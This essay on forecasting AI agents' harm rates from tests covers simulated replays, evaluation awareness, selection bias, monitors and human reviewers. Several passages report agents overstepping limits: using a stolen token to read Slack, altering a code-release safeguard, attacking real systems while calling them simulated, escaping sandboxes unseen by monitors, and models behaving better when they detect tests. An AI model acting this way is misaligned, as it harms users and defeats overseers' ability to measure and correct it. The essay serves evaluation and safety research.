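Replaying agents is harder because the systems their tools act on have changed since the original task. A single coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, query databases or contact other services, and the developer usually can't restore all of these systems to their earlier state. It also can't run an unreleased agent on the live systems, since the agent could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

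Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original record, so that it can return the same result when the new agent makes the same call, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
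- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The copy of the code included files that the user had not added to the project's version history. This matters for tasks like tidying the folder because those files are often the only copies of someone's work.

In the realism test, GPT-5.4 was given the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four.

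That result doesn't guarantee accurate harm rates. The researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this type of judge, so another judge might find flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. If the simulator made a revealing mistake in one task in 1,000, the 49.5% figure would hardly change, but those mistakes could badly distort the estimated rate of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

Comparing harm rates directly is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This supports the simulator's accuracy, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. The sample also includes only tasks whose code the researchers could fully restore. Jobs that depend heavily on outside systems may be harder to restore and more dangerous, so the sample may leave out some of the riskiest work.

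OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before release. Both models had a 0.01% rate of severity-3 misbehaviour, the second most serious level. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. It more often ignored limits the user had set on code changes, acted when the user had only asked a question, or treated existing work as its own, which could well lead an agent to delete the user's files when it tidies up.

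OpenAI advises treating these results as an additional signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose work is different. OpenAI's engineers probably keep better backups than most people, and they may give agents access to more powerful systems. Both π and the mix of hazards, as used for agent A, could therefore differ for outside users.

The 0.01% also depends on the monitor that graded the replays. In repeated runs on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3, the monitor gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts it did so 69% of the time. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed a category from the monitor's instructions, and the monitor then rated less than half of the severity-3 cases as severity 3 or higher. If a new model misbehaves in an unfamiliar way, the true rate could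 therefore be more than double the measured one.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions and took actions beyond the user's intent far more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that the absolute rates remained low. An increase like this is useful to know about when deciding whether to release a model, even if the estimated rates are somewhat off.

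OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 staff tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged misbehaviour of severity 3 or higher in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code.

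Comparing the two models' rates is more reliable than using either rate alone, because a simulator or monitor that misses half the cases for both models leaves the ratio unchanged. The comparison can still mislead if the errors affect the models differently. Astra's simulated endings fooled the judge in only 42.6% of comparisons, and references to being tested appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. Despite the overall improvement, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

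Each of these replays covers only the final turn of a job, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long job. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and later wrote that the most useful evaluations match both the mix and the length of real jobs.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection Yu and colleagues used for their prevalence figures. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two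 models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outsider who forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 should therefore allow for a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That range is too wide for most release decisions, but the forecast can still help distinguish a rare problem from a common one. Replaying the old conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations had never shown this behavior.

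Graders use a model's private reasoning to spot deception, but outsiders usually can't see that either. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it, the average error for the deception-related categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty grew the most, to about three times its original size, because it is hard to detect a model's hidden doubts from its confident answer alone.

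The substitute is much less accurate for behaviour related to agents. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job, and report that errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the rest. They must have calculated this figure differently from the average multiplicative error of 3.6, which covers the same six categories and only two others. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if the six were 37 times as bad on that measure, the average would be far above 3.6. The exact multiple is doubtful, but a second measure of error was also significantly worse for these categories.

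The weakness arises because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, which involves far less agent work than Codex, so the errors for a coding agent could be even larger. Public logs of coding agents, such as the GitHub sessions that Richards and colleagues collected, would be a more natural starting point. Someone with private traffic would first have to check forecasts based on those logs, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

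Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to mark any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Both methods may be detecting a general tendency to misbehave, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings such as made-up facts. They had no private traffic from the other developers, so they could not check the ranking against real use.

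### Events too rare for the sample

Hazards are rare in traffic replayed at its natural frequency, which is why designers plant them in tests. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

The search for new types of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type. Williams and colleagues had calculated in advance that a type occurring in about 0.003% of turns would appear about 20 times among 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that the audit would notice any type with at least ten cases. If it sometimes misses one, a type more common than 0.003% could also have gone unnoticed.

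For rarer events, Williams and colleagues propose oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. They cite work on rare outputs by Angell and colleagues, among others. Suppose a log of 100 million conversations contains ten in which the new model would do something disastrous, and a filter marks 1% of the log, including nine of the ten. Replaying the million marked conversations would find those nine, while a million replays drawn at random would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

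The developer would also have to replay some unmarked conversations, though a small sample of them would probably not include the tenth disaster. OpenAI has since introduced a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

Oversampling recorded conversations can't reveal a danger that none of them would trigger. If the new agent is the first that can operate a company's payment system, the log contains no requests to pay anyone. The developer has to write those tasks by hand, and can only guess their frequency in real use until people start giving them to the agent.

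## Why harm rates measured in tests may not carry over to real use

Every reweighted estimate for agent A combines frequencies from real work with harm rates from the test. The estimate is right only if agent A does harm as often when it meets a hazard at work as it does with the same kind of hazard in the suite. Suppose it did harm in 45% of real hazardous tasks instead of 30%. The company's estimate would still be 0.50%, but the true rate would be 0.65%. At 15%, the true rate would be 0.35%. The same assumption applies to hazard-free tasks. If the background harm rate were 0.4% at work rather than 0.2%, the true rate would be about 0.70%. Better weights can't fix these errors, because weights only change how much each kind of episode counts.

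Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, models an agent that works in one of two regimes, evaluation or deployment, and may pick up cues about which one it is in. An agent that is always careful and one that is careful only during evaluation can produce identical test records, so running more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit on how far behaviour in the two regimes can differ. The limit depends on how much information about the regime is available inside the model when it chooses an action. A high limit makes a large gap possible, but a model with plenty of cues may still behave the same way in both regimes.

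### Agents that can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can distinguish tests from real use. They took records of GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations and in six kinds of test, then used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to classify each complete record as real or a test. They used another monitor to check whether the model's reasoning during the run addressed how its work would be graded or overseen.

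| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Tests for covert scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0.84% |

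The first column of percentages shows what a model can work out when it is asked and given the whole record. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the detector took for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The last column is closer to what happened during the task, and its rates for the two groups of safety tests are more than 500 times the rate in real conversations. None of the six is a suite of ordinary office jobs with planted hazards, so agent A's suite could be easier or harder to recognise as a test.

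If an agent takes more care when it recognises a test, the harm rate measured in tests is lower than the rate in real use. Suppose an agent does harm in 10% of the hazardous tasks it believes are tests and 40% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its harm rate on hazardous tasks is 10.3% in the test suite and 38.5% in real use.

Recognition of tests appears to be common in the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test. This makes it hard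 to argue that the model doesn't notice tests, but considering whether a task is a test is different from concluding that it is one, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary use.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's measurement of how often models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, made with tools for reading a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a substantive choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic's safety document gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and without them nobody can correct a harm rate for awareness. Suppose an audit finds harm in 5% of transcripts. If awareness had prevented harm in every one of the 43%, the rate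 without it would be 48%. If awareness had caused all the harm, the rate without it would be zero.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%, which could be chance. The experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it shows how recognising a test could distort a comparison between models. The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and nearly eight times as often with it. A customer who saw only the second result would greatly overestimate how much the upgrade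 reduces cheating.

Even the 34% may be too low as a guide to real use, since Fable 5.2 could have recognised the trap without any announcement. It cheated in almost none of the runs in most of peralice's other trap environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with an accidental flaw in its scoring.

### When the agent treats the danger as unreal

Recognizing a test could also raise an agent's measured harm rate. An agent that believes a customer database is fake has less reason to protect it, so it might do damage that it would avoid in real use. A developer who sees a bad result may be inclined to accept this explanation.

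In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises because they believed those targets were part of the exercise. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and their written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew its conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

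Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents and changed what they could see. When it made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, though it carried on in most reruns. Lowering every model's measured harm rate by the same amount, on the grounds that the model thought it was a game, would therefore have been wrong for at least Mythos 5.

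AISI reached a similar result after a separate incident in its own testing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model concludes in its reasoning that nothing is real.

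That advice is sound for deciding whether a problem exists, but it doesn't provide a rate. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Their rate with real systems could be lower than 30% if that statement was sincere, or about the same if they would find an excuse anyway. The reason for the improvement from 80% is also unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated.

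In these exercises, someone had told the model to attack a computer. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an agent would behave while tidying a folder. But in ordinary use, too, it is hard to infer from an agent's stated beliefs how it would act if the stakes were real.

### Hazards kept because an earlier model failed

Designers sometimes keep test tasks because an earlier model failed on them, as with OpenAI's difficult prompts and many of the tasks in *RiOSWorld*. These tasks tend to be harder than typical ones of the same kind, so the measured harm rate is higher than in real use, even if the company knows exactly how common that kind of task is.

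Agent A's suite includes lookalikes, such as two customers with the same name. Suppose 80% of the lookalikes in real work are easy, for example because the two customers live in different countries, and 20% are hard. Agent A does harm in 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 15% overall. The designers draft 100 lookalike tasks in the same proportions and run each one once with an older model. The older model does harm in 10% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, and the designers keep only the tasks in which it did harm.

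| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks drafted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Tasks kept | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Agent A's expected harms in drafted tasks | 4 | 11 | 15 (15%) |
| Agent A's expected harms in kept tasks | 0.4 | 7.7 | 8.1 (37%) |

Agent A's measured harm rate on lookalikes is now 37% instead of 15%. The company multiplies it by the correct prevalence of 0.75% and gets a contribution of 0.28% of all tasks, instead of the true 0.11%. This raises the estimated total for agent A from 0.39% to 0.56%. The weight for lookalikes as a group is correct, but the group now contains almost no easy cases. If the company's staff can recognise hard lookalikes in the log, they can remove the error by putting them in a separate group.

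The same selection exaggerates how much safer new models are than the older one. The designers kept the 22 tasks that the older model failed, so its failure rate on them is 100%, compared with 37% for agent A. On the full set of drafted tasks, the older model does harm 22% of the time and agent A 15%. Some of the older model's failures were bad luck, and it would fail about 48% of the 22 tasks if the designers ran it on them again. They should therefore rerun the older model and discard the selection runs.

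Selection can also hide harm, because a new model may fail in situations that its predecessor handled well, and the designers will have discarded those tasks. That may be why OpenAI's difficult prompts on extremism missed GPT-5.4's failures. Selected tasks usually overstate the rate of harm from old weaknesses and may not measure harm from new ones at all.

### Approvals, permissions and monitors

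In a test, an agent's mistake usually takes effect at once. At work, a person may have to approve the command, the agent may lack permission to run it, or an automated monitor may block it. A test without these protections measures how often the agent attempts harm, and the rate of completed harm in use is lower:

rate of completed harm = rate of attempted harm × fraction of attempts that the safeguards miss

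If agent A's 0.50% is a rate of attempts and the company's safeguards miss 40% of them, about 0.20% of tasks end in harm.

Harm rates can differ greatly between a model tested without safeguards and the product that ships with them. The Claude models in the July incidents ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products. Anthropic later tested those safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to reliably estimate how often the safeguards miss, but they show why a harm rate from an unprotected model shouldn't be applied to the protected product.

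A company that measures a monitor's miss rate on one agent can't assume the rate will be the same for the next. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. A company that had calibrated its monitor on an earlier model would have been far too confident in its ability to catch Mythos 5.2.

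Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic found that one set of these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too were persuaded by the model's argument that everything was simulated. The formula above is still correct in such a case, but an average miss rate from other incidents would be the wrong input, because a monitor may be more likely to miss the attempts that the agent justifies most convincingly.

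### Rare dangers and human reviewers

People who check for danger miss more of it when it is rare. In a 2005 study in Nature, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among other objects in a task that imitated airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also appeared among specialists at work, not only among laboratory volunteers, who might have been bored. In a study reported in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

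Part of the effect may come from haste rather than a failure to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that volunteers corrected many of their misses when they could take back their last answer. They had grown so used to answering "no" that they pressed the key before they had finished deciding. This is encouraging for baggage screeners, who can call a bag back, but less so for someone who has just approved a command that wipes a disk.

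Approving an agent's actions resembles these tasks in that nearly every request is harmless. Claude Code users approve almost all the requests they see. Most of those approvals are probably correct, but users could easily form a habit of saying yes. Reviewers of AI systems do sometimes dismiss real problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its staff dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been. Those warnings concerned training material rather than an agent's actions. Rarity may also have had little to do with the dismissals, because problems in the environments were fairly common, with Anthropic flagging more than 10% of them during one review.

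If the effect holds for people who supervise agents, reweighting a supervised test will underestimate harm. Suppose the company's reviewers check all of agent A's actions during the test, where about one task in seven contains a harmful attempt, and miss 10% of those attempts. At work, only one task in 200 (0.50%) contains a harmful attempt, so reweighting gives a harm rate of 0.50% × 10%, or about 0.05% of real tasks. But if the reviewers miss 30% of attempts when they are this rare, the true rate is 0.15%, three times the estimate.

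Completed harm then no longer falls in proportion to harmful attempts. Suppose a safer version of agent A makes half as many harmful attempts, and the reviewers miss 35% of them instead of 30% because they see fewer. Completed harm falls from 0.15% to about 0.09%, which is a reduction of roughly 40% rather than 50%. The safer agent is still the better choice, but the company would be wrong to promise its staff that accidents will halve.

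### Episodes that affect one another

Test designers normally reset the computer after each run. In real use, an agent returns to folders it changed earlier and may carry notes from one job to the next, so harm in one episode can change the chance of harm in another.

Starting each test fresh can bias the average harm rate in either direction. Once agent A has deleted the only copy of a file, it can't delete that file again, so repeated work in one folder may be safer than repeated fresh tests. Memory, however, can raise the harm rate. Suppose that in one task in 1,000 the agent saves a mistaken rule, such as that files with a certain ending are always safe to delete. The rule then raises its harm rate by 20 percentage points for the next 50 tasks, until someone notices. That adds 0.001 × 50 × 0.20 = 0.01 harms per task, or one percentage point, which is twice agent A's estimated rate of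 0.5%. This increase would not show up in a suite that wipes the agent's memory after every run.

A long job can also change how an agent interprets what it sees. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from its run, without the earlier history, they were much more likely to read those results as signs of a real system than the model had been at the time, after hours of work on a mistaken premise. A suite of five-minute tasks gives an agent little time to build up such a history, so it may underestimate the harm rate in long jobs.

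Even if the average is right, dependence makes it less certain. If an analyst has several tasks from each session, the usual correction is

equivalent number of independent tasks = number of tasks ÷ (1 + (tasks per session − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation expresses how much more alike two tasks from one session are than two from different sessions. With 10,000 tasks in sessions of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the data are worth about 3,450 independent tasks. Anthropic's incidents show how strong the clustering can be. They comprised seven runs, but four of those were runs of a single exercise with one model, and all four hit the same target. If the analyst treats the seven as independent, the 95% interval for their underlying rate extends from 0.4 to 2.1 times the observed value. With four independent events it extends from about 0.3 to 2.6 times.

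Clustering also changes how a given harm rate affects users. At 0.5% per task, someone who gives an agent 200 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one harm if the harms are independent. If harms come in groups of ten, the chance is about 10%, but an affected user suffers ten harms at once, such as ten lost files.

### Checking the assumption

One check is to run the same hazardous tasks at several hazard shares, for example 50%, 10% and 1%, and compare the conditional harm rates. The mammogram study did this with two shares. The check isn't useful for an agent that starts every task afresh and never sees the rest of the queue, because the share can't affect it. It is worth running when something links the tasks, such as a shared memory, a long session or a human reviewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reviewers' miss rate from 10% to 30%, the company would need about 60 harmful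 attempts at each share. At one attempt in 200 tasks, the rarest condition would require about 12,000 tasks. The company could save money by having reviewers read recorded requests instead of running the agent again, but reviewers might read them differently when no real files are at stake.

The company can check whether the agent recognises tests by varying the cues while keeping the hazard the same. It can add a line announcing a test, as peralice did, or replace an obviously artificial folder with a copy of a real one. If agent A's harm rate barely moves, the company has some reason to trust that rate, although the agent may be responding to a cue that nobody thought to vary. Developers can also try to remove the agent's access to such cues. Santos-Grueiro trained open models so that simple detectors were less able to distinguish tests from real use based on a chosen part of the model's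 internal activity. This reduced misbehaviour that depended on that distinction, with no measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases, however, the behaviour improved even though the detectors could still make the distinction, and in others it improved and then relapsed as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't.

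The most direct check is to compare the prediction with what happens after release. The company predicted that 0.20% of tasks would involve a lone copy and that agent A would do harm in 30% of those, so it should expect about 200 such tasks and 60 harms in 100,000 tasks. Suppose it finds 90 harms. If the harms are independent, that is too many to be explained by chance, but to learn which part of the prediction was wrong, the company also has to count the lone copies that agent A left intact. If it finds 300 tasks with a lone copy in total, the harm rate is still 30% and the hazard was more common than the log had suggested. If it finds 200, the hazard was as common as predicted, and agent A does harm in 45% of cases in real use instead of the 30% measured in the test.
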